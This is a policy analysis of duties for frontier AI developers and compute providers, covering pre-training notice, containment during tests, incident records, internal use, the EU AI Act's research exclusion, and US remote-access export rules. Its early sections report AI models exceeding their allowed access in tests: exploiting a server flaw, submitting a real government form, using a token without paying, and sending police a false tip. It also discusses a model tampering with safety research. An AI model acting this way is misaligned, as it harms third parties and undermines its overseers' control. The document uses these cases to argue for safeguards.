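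Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases. Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's analysis tool, found a flaw in the server's code and used it to finish the calculation. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude Mythos 5 used a token from a state agency's dashboard to query a database without paying, during internal use rather than a test. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to carry out example tasks on random web pages and sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide.

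Anthropic rates the real-world impact of the October cases as minimal, and the police say the tip went to spam. But Anthropic did not find the tip, dated 18 July, until 28 September, and the police called the 72-day delay unacceptable.

The October cases support duties on testing and internal use better than duties on training itself. During pre-training a model only predicts text and takes no actions, so it cannot break into anything. The danger begins when the developer gives it tools, in reinforcement learning, testing or everyday work. Several of the models were already available to customers. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's cheaper models, and a high compute threshold might not cover it. A standard could avoid this gap by using compute to identify the developer and then applying its containment rules to all of that developer's models.

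EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen has cited losses of control over agents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

### What developers must already do

The table compares eight possible duties with existing rules. The EU's July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. The column on state laws mainly describes California's.

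| Duty | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | US state laws | Company safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a run | Required by Article 52 | Not required for individual runs | Not a usual commitment |
| Forecast of capabilities | Expected from developers that contest their classification; the Code asks when a higher risk tier is likely | Not required | At the company's discretion |
| Risk assessment before training | Continuous assessment, from the start of the main run | Required before release or extensive internal use | Usually tied to tests of a trained model |
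| Security of cluster and weights | Required by Article 55; details in the Code | Large developers must publish their practices for unreleased weights | Common, at levels the company sets |
| Tests at set points | The Code requires them, at points the developer chooses | No fixed points | At points the company chooses |
| Conditions for stopping | The Code requires them, under the developer's own criteria | None beyond the developer's own framework | Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in 2026 |
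| Records | Required by Annex XI and the Code | Developers must keep unredacted copies of published documents | Varies |
| Limits on internal use | Disputed | California requires regular summaries of risk assessments | Anthropic publishes risk reports |

### Forecasts and risk assessments

After the scaling experiments, a developer can estimate how the full model will perform. Meta did this for Llama 3.1 405B by extrapolating from small models, and its forecast for a set of school science questions was only slightly too low. The Commission expects forecast test results from developers that want to prove their model is not among the most advanced, and these developers have the most to gain from predicting a weak model.

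Erben and colleagues mention a more useful version, in which every developer predicts its results and faces further requirements if it predicts badly. Comparing the predictions with the results would show the regulator how well the developer understands its models. But an accurate forecast of exam scores gives little warning of a break-out. A standard should have developers forecast particular abilities, such as finding software flaws, and state the level of ability at which they would strengthen their safeguards.

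Assessing risks before training is worthwhile because some precautions are easy only at that stage. For example, a developer can choose training data that omits instructions for making pathogens, but removing that knowledge from a finished model is much harder. The EU requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, but this duty starts slightly too late to cover the choice of data, because the Commission considers the lifecycle to begin with the main pre-training run.

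A standard could require a short assessment a month before the run. It would include the forecast, the test results of the developer's previous model, a description of the material left out of the training data and the plan for containing the model during tests. The regulator should treat planned safeguards as promises. The Commission already does not accept them as a reason to exempt a model from the systemic-risk class.

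Researchers may object that such duties slow them down. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish models and code alongside their papers could face the same rules as Meta or Google, without the time, budget or expertise to comply. This is a good argument against applying the duties to small models, but a weak one for training runs of 10²⁵ operations, which few universities can reach.

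For large developers, the cost of filing a notice depends on whether they have to wait before training. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, 20,000 H100s cost $960,000 a day, and the whole example run costs about $114 million. If the cluster stood idle during a four-week regulatory review, the developer would lose $27 million, nearly a quarter of the cost of the run. Filing the notice during the scaling experiments costs almost nothing, because the developer needs the same figures for its own planning. A standard could let training start on the planned date unless the regulator objects.

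### Security of the cluster, the weights and the tests

Security has to be in place before the run starts, since a half-trained model may already be worth stealing. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires adequate protection of the model and its physical infrastructure. California requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and their own staff. Drafters of an international standard could combine the two requirements and set a minimum level of security, which California leaves to the developer.

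Most security rules are meant to stop intruders, but after the 2026 incidents, standards also need rules to contain the model. Constantin reports that Virkkunen has asked developers whether their models can break out of the environments they run in. A misunderstanding with an outside partner about internet access caused Anthropic's four most serious cases. A clause requiring one named person to check the connection before each test might have prevented this, whereas a requirement for "secure testing" would not have.

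Anthropic has since built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Tribune reports in *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* that the new blocking tools stopped every reported October case when Anthropic tested them. That test is weak because the company knew about those cases when it built the tools. A standard should require tests with escape methods the builders have not seen.

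A model tested offline may behave differently when connected to the real internet. Drafters could permit live access in tests if the developer blocks forms, logins and payments by default and a person monitors the results in real time.

### Tests during training and conditions for stopping

Signatories of the EU Code commit to lighter evaluations at trigger points during development, which they can define by time, training compute or stage of work. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, was more specific, calling for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), or every three months.

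In the example run, a rule requiring a test at each fourfold increase in compute, counted back from the end, would put tests on about day 7, day 30 and the last day, day 118. There would be no test during the three months before the last day, when the model does three-quarters of its training. A rule based on doublings would add tests on about day 15 and day 59. Drafters could also require a test before the developer first gives the model tools or internet access, regardless of how much compute the run has used, and the evidence in the October report indicates that this test matters most.

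Testing a model during training is of little use unless some result would stop the run. Signatories of the Code promise to continue with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but they set the criteria for this themselves. The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy went further and committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.

Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of the policy. It argued that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the lead to less careful ones. The Next Web reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that critics cite the decision against Anthropic, including the organisers of a statement that calls it "not a safe AI company".

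The decision is evidence against relying on company frameworks, because the company could withdraw its own promise. But Anthropic's argument applies to voluntary standards too, since a developer that expects its rivals to ignore a stopping rule has the same reason to ignore it. The rule needs to bind all leading developers at once, through law or a condition in their compute contracts.

Stopping a run is technically simple because developers save checkpoints anyway. Pausing the example run for one week would cost about $6.7 million, or 6 per cent of the total. It is harder to write conditions that an outsider can verify. People can dispute whether a risk is "unacceptable", but it is easier to establish whether a specific event has occurred. A standard could say, "The developer shall suspend the run if the model gains access to a system outside its test environment, until a person independent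 of the project has reviewed the cause."

### Records

The AI Act requires developers to document how they trained a model, and the Code adds records of risk assessments and safeguards. Neither a compute total nor a risk assessment would have revealed the 2026 incidents. Anthropic found them because it had kept transcripts of what its models did, though the first search missed one case that was already six months old.

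A standard should therefore cover the models' actions as well as the training run. It could require developers to keep transcripts of every test in which a model has tools and, within a fixed time, to search those from tests with internet access. A limit of seven days would be ambitious but realistic. In its wider search, Anthropic first filtered 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and then had Claude review the remaining 9.2 million.

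Developers should also have to report incidents that their records reveal. Most of California's definitions of a critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. If a model hacked three companies without hurting anyone, the incident probably wouldn't meet any of these definitions. It would be better to require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to anyone else's systems, whatever the damage.

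### Use inside the company

Companies often use a model themselves before they sell it, and may give it access to code, research and other models. An Anthropic risk report that cites version 3.0 of the company's policy considers the risk that a model could exploit this access to tamper with its owner's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Such tampering could make later models more dangerous, even if no one outside the company used the first one.

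California comes closest to regulating internal use of AI models. Large developers must cover it in their published frameworks. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and give the state in writing. They don't have to ask permission or limit what the models can do. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that, under the European Commission's guidelines, using a model internally counts as placing it on the market if the processes it's used for are essential to a product or service for others, or affect people's rights in the EU. A model used only to help design its successor might not meet that definition.

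Drafters could treat a developer's internal use of a model as a release to a small group. The developer would complete the same dangerous-capability tests as for a customer release before letting staff outside the testing team use the model. It would then list the systems the model may access and require human approval for changes to security settings or to the training of other models.

### Whether the EU's research exclusion covers testing

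The AI Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems ..." before those systems or models reach the market or enter service (Article 2(8)). This exclusion is meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science (Recital 25). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Küsters, of the think tank cep, concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

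The Commission at least partly disagrees. Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act covers these models' whole life cycle, according to Cointelegraph's *La responsabile tecnologica dell’UE afferma che il blocco può gestire i rischi*. A more cautious official, quoted by Punto Informatico, said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

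The official's version has little support in the Act's text. The Act defines "placing on the market" as the first supply of a model in the course of a commercial activity, and a model that breaks into a server is not being supplied to anyone.

The Commission has better arguments. Article 52 requires developers to give notice as soon as they know that a model will cross the threshold, and according to recital 112 they can know this before training is complete. If the whole Act were suspended until release, that early notice would have no legal basis. Under Article 2(8), the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The October cases, in which Claude worked on live websites, come closer to that description than a break-out from a simulation does, although the Act's definition concerns planned tests of a system for its intended purpose. The exclusion also applies only before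 a model reaches the market, so it does not cover further tests of a model already on sale.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues that the Act can apply as soon as a company starts using a system internally, because the exemption in Article 2(8) ends when a system enters service. On this reading, a laboratory could test a new model freely but would have duties once its engineers started to rely on it. That boundary is sensible, though the Act would still not cover a model that breaks out during an early test.

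The dispute may soon reach a court. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can demand documents showing that a developer has met its duties, and can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient. OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office found them inadequate and sent formal requests, Constantin reports. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. Those sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would then not have to settle whether an escaped model is on the market, but the duty to assess risks would still have to apply before release.

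An international standard could avoid the problem if its drafters defined the scope by what the developer does, such as committing compute above the threshold or giving a model access to tools, without reference to the market. It could still exempt academic work below the threshold.

### Proposals in the United States

The US briefly imposed a duty similar to the EU's. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report current and planned training of the largest models, including how they protected the process against attack. Since President Trump revoked it, no federal rule has required notice of a training run. But Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that, on the day of Anthropic's October report, the Trump administration said it was requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their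 models. The requirement covers incidents during testing, but only after the harm has occurred.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published in Transformer, compares three larger proposals from members of Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which would come too late for incidents like those of 2026.

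The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would do the most to govern development. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could watch tests and internal use as they happen instead of waiting for the developer's report. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If a model hacked a university's server, the university could seek compensation, so developers would have a financial reason to contain models during testing. The liability would need to cover unreleased models explicitly, or developers would raise the same defence as in Europe.

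The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. None of the EU or state rules in the table above contains such a power. Enforcing these limits before training would require a forecast of the capabilities a planned run will produce, and compute alone is too crude a measure for that. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months. If the largest training runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year, they would be 8 to 11 times as large by then.

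## Duties for data centres and cloud providers

A developer that wants to avoid its duties may not report a training run, but it still needs thousands of chips, and someone owns them, houses them and pays for their power. A standard could therefore require the holders of the chips to register large clusters and to check who their customers are and what they want the compute for. From 2023 to 2025, the United States required reports on clusters. Since November 2026 it has also restricted the renting of American chips abroad, with rules that force foreign data centres to check their customers.

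### What a register entry contains

The Global Compute Registry proposed in 2024 would record the location, capacity, users and purposes of each cluster. New US rules require some chip suppliers to send the government more detailed reports every month. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these reports list the parties and their ultimate parent companies, the destination and end users, the product, its speed, the quantity and the date. Malaysia plans to collect similar details from data centres, along with their power use.

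The table combines these sources into one possible entry for the cluster of 20,000 H100s from the earlier examples. TPP (total processing performance) is how US export rules measure chip speed.

| Field | Example entry | Existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Name and identifier of the company and its ultimate parent | US monthly reports |
| Operator | Name of the company that controls access to the chips | Malaysian plan |
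| Location | Address of the data centre | Executive Order 14110, Malaysian plan |
| Chips | H100, 20,000 units | US monthly reports |
| Capacity | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in 16-bit format, 317 million TPP | Executive Order 14110, US monthly reports |
| Links | Network speed, and any other sites that share the work | Executive Order 14110, US remote-access rule |
| Power | 25 megawatts before cooling | Malaysian plan |
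| Use | Share of chip-hours spent on training, inference and non-AI work | 2024 registry proposal, in part |
| Large customers | Identifier and chip-hours of each | Malaysian plan, in part |
| Changes | Date, quantity and recipient of any chips sold or moved | US monthly reports |

Drafters could identify companies by their Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character ISO-standard code that banks already use. If every register and provider used the same code, a regulator could add up one company's chips across several countries.

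About 1,600 H100s can perform 10²⁵ operations in six months, according to the earlier formula for cluster thresholds. A register that supports the EU's threshold should therefore cover clusters of about that size (25 million TPP) and above.

Owners would also have to report changes. A percentage would be a poor trigger, because 5 per cent of a 20,000-chip cluster is 1,000 H100s, which could perform in just under four months as many operations as DeepSeek used for R1. A fixed amount works better, such as 4 million TPP, or about 250 H100s. The rule could read "The owner shall report any transfer of more than 4 million TPP within 30 days".

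### Checking a customer

Suppose a company in Singapore asks a provider for 1,000 H100s for four months. The provider first confirms that the company exists and that the person signing the contract is authorised to act for it. It then traces ownership to the ultimate parent company and looks for anyone who controls the company without owning most of it. A provider that checked only the company named on the contract would treat ten subsidiaries of one developer as ten small customers.

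The provider also has to ask whether the customer will train a model, run one or do something else, and for whom. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) recommends asking who ultimately benefits from the work and whether an intermediary stands between that party and the provider. Because customers can lie about this, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises providers to write the stated use into the contract, prohibit resale to restricted companies, and reserve the right to audit, suspend or end the service.

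The provider can work out the amount of compute without looking at the customer's data or code. The order's 2.88 million chip-hours would amount to 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations at the chips' full 16-bit speed, just above the EU's threshold, but only 4.1 × 10²⁴ at 40 per cent utilisation. Whenever the full-speed figure exceeds a threshold, the provider should ask for the customer's estimate, since the customer knows its utilisation and number format.

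A provider should refuse an order if the customer won't identify its owners or state a purpose. It should also report the refusal to the authorities, because otherwise the customer can try another provider that doesn't know about it. The provider should also report customers above the compute threshold and suspicious patterns, such as several accounts with one owner that each stay slightly below the threshold. It should check a customer's owners and purpose again when the customer's use grows or changes, because a company that rents chips to run a chatbot may later use them to train a model.

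### From cluster reports to customer checks

Under Executive Order 14110, owners of large clusters had to report the location and total computing power of their machines. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. That September it proposed quarterly reports on the largest training runs and clusters.

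Neither proposal had become a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A month earlier, The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) had said the department might update the cloud proposal before the end of the year.

Export controls continued separately. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but apparently could rent them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China rents abroad about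 a fifth of its AI compute, and about a third of the compute it can use to train the most advanced models.

Customer checks first appeared in this track as a condition of sale, when the United States set terms in January 2026 for exporting certain chips to China. The text in the Federal Register requires the buyer to screen its own customers rigorously and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

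### The remote-access rule of November 2026

In mid-November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, released a much broader rule. It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it already applies, although the public can comment until January 2027. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, said he had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written itself.

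A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, if it knows they will go to a foreign data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Katten lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that the chips will go to such a data centre, so a supplier cannot avoid the licence requirement by not asking.

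The law firms describe the 12 million TPP limit differently. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS counts the access that restricted companies receive, which suggests one total for all of them. Katten advises data centres to track the total for each customer group. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 100 H100s in one data centre, they would have 15.8 million TPP together, which exceeds the limit if all restricted companies are counted as one total. If they are counted separately, each would have about 1.6 million TPP, far below the limit.

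Access is also counted across linked data centres, which Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Sites need only a digital link to count as linked, which closes the gap in the 2023 order that let owners avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between two sites.

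The supplier must find out what checks the data centre carries out on its customers, including whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the operator refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This presumption puts commercial pressure on data centres that BIS could hardly inspect, since an operator that keeps no customer records may be unable to buy more chips.

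Customers from unrestricted countries can also trigger the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes a passage that covers a customer that trains models for a Chinese company, helps train them, or provides models to it. A data centre would have to know what its customer will do with the finished model, and the customer may not have decided that when it rents the chips.

A data centre's owner or operator needs a licence to start giving restricted companies more than 12 million TPP from chips it already has, even if it had no part in the original shipment. Suppliers that ship without a licence must therefore tell the recipient about this requirement, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes.

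Data centres that already served restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. After that they may "face future export restrictions", according to the text quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS will decide each application individually.

One exception covers compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, if the supplier reports the arrangement. Katten warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this exception by requiring a licence for such services after 90 days.

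The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips there were never exported. A Chinese company could still rent the same H100s in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this point.

### Twelve million TPP in chips and operations

TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an H100 in 16-bit format, this is

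989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

In 8-bit format the chip is twice as fast and the numbers are half as long, so the result is the same. A limit of 12 million TPP is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

and the 758th H100 exceeds it. By The National Law Review's estimates, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 223 of its B300s would also exceed it. The measure has a drawback for safety rules, because a chip counts at its highest TPP in any format. Two clusters with equal TPP can therefore differ in the 16-bit speed that matters for many training runs.

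At 40 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s perform

758 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.40 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds = 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

in 90 days. The table shows how long they would need to reach other totals.

| Total | FLOP | Time for 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's guide value for general-purpose models | 10²³ | 4 days |
| DeepSeek's R1, by the earlier estimate | 4 × 10²⁴ | 5 months |
| The EU's threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Nearly 13 months |
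| The threshold in California, New York and South Korea | 10²⁶ | More than 10 years |

A cluster at the US limit would take more than twice as long as a typical large training run to reach the EU's threshold. It would draw just under a megawatt before cooling, while BIS, in its May 2025 guidance, asked exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Converted to 16-bit speed, the limit is less than a hundredth of the cluster limit in Executive Order 14110.

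The numbers differ this much because the rules have different aims. Safety rules are meant to identify the few training runs that could produce a dangerous model, whoever the developer is, while export controls are meant to keep particular companies from obtaining much compute. An American developer could perform 10²⁷ operations in a Malaysian data centre without triggering the remote-access rule, but a Chinese company using 800 H100s there to forecast the weather would trigger it.

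Export controls are also based on capacity, regardless of how long the customer uses it. This makes sense if the concern is what a rival could do with the chips, but a safety threshold must also include the number of hours. Drafters of a safety standard should therefore not copy the figure of 12 million TPP, though they could adopt the methods of adding up linked sites, tracing ownership, covering later changes of use and treating a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

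The low limit has some value for safety, because 758 H100s could probably train a model like R1 in five months. But the US rule would reveal such a run only if a restricted company were behind it.

### The dispute over legal authority

BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that export rules do not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but it has not become law. Opponents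 of the interim final rule can cite BIS's support for the bill as evidence that it did not already have this power.

BIS's case is strongest for licences on new shipments, because restricting exports by intended use is ordinary export control. It is weaker for chips already abroad, because BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as a transfer within the foreign country, even though the chips stay where they are and only the customers change. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licences for existing services would lift.

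BIS's account of what its rules already required is the hardest part to defend. Since 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to export chips "for an entity" with headquarters in a restricted country. BIS now maintains that this requirement always covered exports to data centres where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of the compute. It urges companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Many providers had understood the older opinions to mean that renting out compute was lawful, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable.

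An international standard could avoid much of this dispute, because a provider can agree to check its customers in its contract with a chip supplier. Any government that makes the standard compulsory should write a law that expressly covers renting compute.

### Malaysia's planned register

Malaysia is planning a national register for a different reason, to find out whether chips that enter the country stay there. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced on 12 November that companies planning data centres would have to disclose the operators, the locations and the number of AI chips they bring in (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* also lists power use and the identities of the largest customers. The government intends to keep collecting this information throughout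 a data centre's life.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows why both duties matter. Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and US authorities are investigating whether it also diverted chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The company says it takes its obligations under US law seriously. A register could help establish whether the chips are still in the data centres, but a customer check would be needed to show who uses them.

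The Malaysian plan would require disclosure only of chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), so the register's coverage would change whenever the US revised its list. An international standard should avoid these gaps. Setting a minimum chip speed would make coverage more stable and include chips from any country.

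A chip count alone is also too vague. By The National Law Review's figures, 1,000 B300s have more than three times the TPP of 1,000 H100s, but the minister did not specify whether operators would have to name the chip model. Tom's Hardware points out that power use cannot supply the missing information, because chips have different power ratings and rarely draw exactly the rated amount.

Malaysia's Digital Ministry expects to put the bill to parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. On 1 December Johari asked Washington for a list of the companies that import Nvidia's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. A government that starts a register after the chips have arrived depends on the seller's records to fill it. Drafters could require suppliers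 to report each large delivery to the receiving country as well as to their own government.

### Privacy, confidentiality and cost

Customer checks can reveal trade secrets. The size and start date of an order indicate when a developer will have its next model and roughly how large it will be. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also develop models, so their cloud customers may be revealing their plans to a competitor. A standard could require providers to restrict the answers to a separate compliance team, or let customers send the sensitive parts directly to the regulator and give the provider only a receipt.

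Existing confidentiality agreements are another obstacle. They bind most Malaysian operators, according to Royce Tan, an MBSB Research analyst quoted in The Straits Times, who calls for a secure reporting channel that protects commercially sensitive information. New contracts would need a clause allowing disclosure to the regulator, and a law would have to override the old ones. The register could have a public part for national totals and a confidential part for locations and customers, partly because a public list of addresses would help thieves and saboteurs.

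The privacy objection is strong enough to justify exempting most customers from full checks. Performing 10²⁵ operations takes at least 2.8 million H100-hours, even at full 16-bit speed. Full checks could start at a tenth of that, 280,000 H100-hours a year, which would cost about $560,000 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. The lower threshold allows for customers that use 8-bit training or split their work between a few providers. Smaller customers would give only the details that providers already need for billing.

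Export control makes such a limited check harder to maintain. To apply the US rule, a provider has to know the nationality of its customers' owners. If BIS counts all restricted companies together, the provider may have to ask even small customers. Chinese customers would reasonably suspect that answers given for safety purposes would reach American officials, which could make China reluctant to accept a common standard. Drafters could ask for ownership solely to add up a group's compute, and forbid the register's staff to share the answers for trade enforcement. But a government could still use its own law to demand the same information from a provider.

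The American Action Forum, a US think tank, warns in *AI Export Controls* that bills such as the Remote Access Security Act would probably limit innovation in the United States as well as abroad. The direct cost of the checks, however, should be bearable for large orders. Renting 758 H100s for 90 days costs about $3.3 million, and BIS expects only about a hundred additional licence applications a year, according to ChinaTalk.

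Delay and uncertainty are likely to cost more. BIS has not published any factors for deciding data centre licences, so an operator cannot predict whether it may keep a customer. Katten advises lenders to examine export-control risks before they finance a data centre. This may raise costs even for projects that never serve a restricted company. A standard with fixed questions and a published threshold would be cheaper to follow than a rule that lets an official decide each case.

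### Split orders and developers with their own chips

The US rule does not fully prevent customers from splitting their work among providers. If a restricted company rented 500 H100s from each of two unrelated data centres, it would have 15.8 million TPP, but neither provider would exceed the limit on its own. The rule adds the two together only if the sites are linked. The definition does not make clear whether a customer links them by connecting its rented machines over the internet.

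Some work is easier to split across providers than other work. Chips in a conventional training run exchange results constantly, so a run spread over distant sites slows down unless the links are very fast. Generating synthetic data needs no such exchange, so a customer could spread it over ten providers with little loss of efficiency. A standard could require every provider to send the regulator each large customer's identifier and chip-hours. The regulator could then add up each customer's total without showing one provider what another sells. This would be more reliable than requiring customers to declare their other providers, because a customer that wants to hide its total use would omit them.

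Tan points out that colocation operators, which rent out only space and power, may know little about who ultimately uses the chips, because their tenants own the machines and may sell access to others. Whoever controls access to the chips should therefore have to check customers, while the owner of the building should report its tenants and their power use to the register. An intermediary that resells the compute should have to carry out the same checks and pass on the results.

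Some of the largest developers use their own compute instead of renting it from a provider. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on its own clusters, and Google trains its models in its own data centres. Customer checks alone would put the heaviest burden on developers that rent, which tend to be smaller, and miss some of the companies with the most compute. For developers that own their chips, a standard has to rely mainly on registration. It could also require a department that does not report to the research team to keep the same record of chip-hours for each internal project that a provider would keep for a customer.

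Even these developers usually have to buy chips from someone else. Drafters could require suppliers to ask for a register number before delivering enough chips for a reportable cluster, much as the US rule requires suppliers to ask about a data centre's customers. Google is a partial exception because it designs its own AI chips, but outside manufacturers make them, so in such cases the manufacturer would have to ask for the number.

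## Allocating compute among researchers and countries

A register of clusters would show who owns AI chips, but most researchers own few or none and depend on others for access. A standard on distribution could set out how to measure who has compute, how public schemes choose between applicants, what conditions they attach to a grant, and what they report afterwards. Several organisations already measure the distribution, but their results differ widely because they count different things.

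### How much compute each country has

About 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimates date from October 2026 and combine customs records with data on domestic production. The American share was 60 to 63 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's figures. China received about 18 per cent of the chips, but its share of compute was smaller because those chips were slower on average.

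*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) covers about 500 large AI clusters, using data from company announcements, published rankings and web searches. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the clusters' total performance and China 15 per cent. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity, so one missing cluster could shift the shares, but two quite different methods give similar figures for the American share. China's share is less certain, partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025.

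ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers at Oxford counted the hubs where large cloud companies rent out AI hardware and found 132 in 33 countries. Only 24 of those countries had hardware suitable for training. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

| Measure | United States | China | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips supplied since 2022, by computing power (Epoch AI) | 72% | About 10% | Who uses the chips |
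| Performance of known AI clusters, March 2025 (Pilz and colleagues) | 75% | 15% | At least 80% of world capacity |
| Public cloud hubs with AI chips (ITPro) | 26 of 132, or 20% | 22 of 132, or 17% | The size of each hub, and all private clusters |

The American share is much lower in the last row because each hub counts once, whether it has a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. A hub's location also doesn't show who owns it. American companies operate 87 hubs worldwide, more than three times as many as the United States hosts, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*.

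The OECD uses a similar method. In a 2023 pilot, it found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, and only 13 OECD countries had public cloud hardware fit for training advanced models. *The geography of AI compute*, which explains the work, acknowledges that the count shows which chips are available in a place but not how many. Better data would have to come from the cloud companies, and TIME reports that they keep the number and location of their chips highly confidential.

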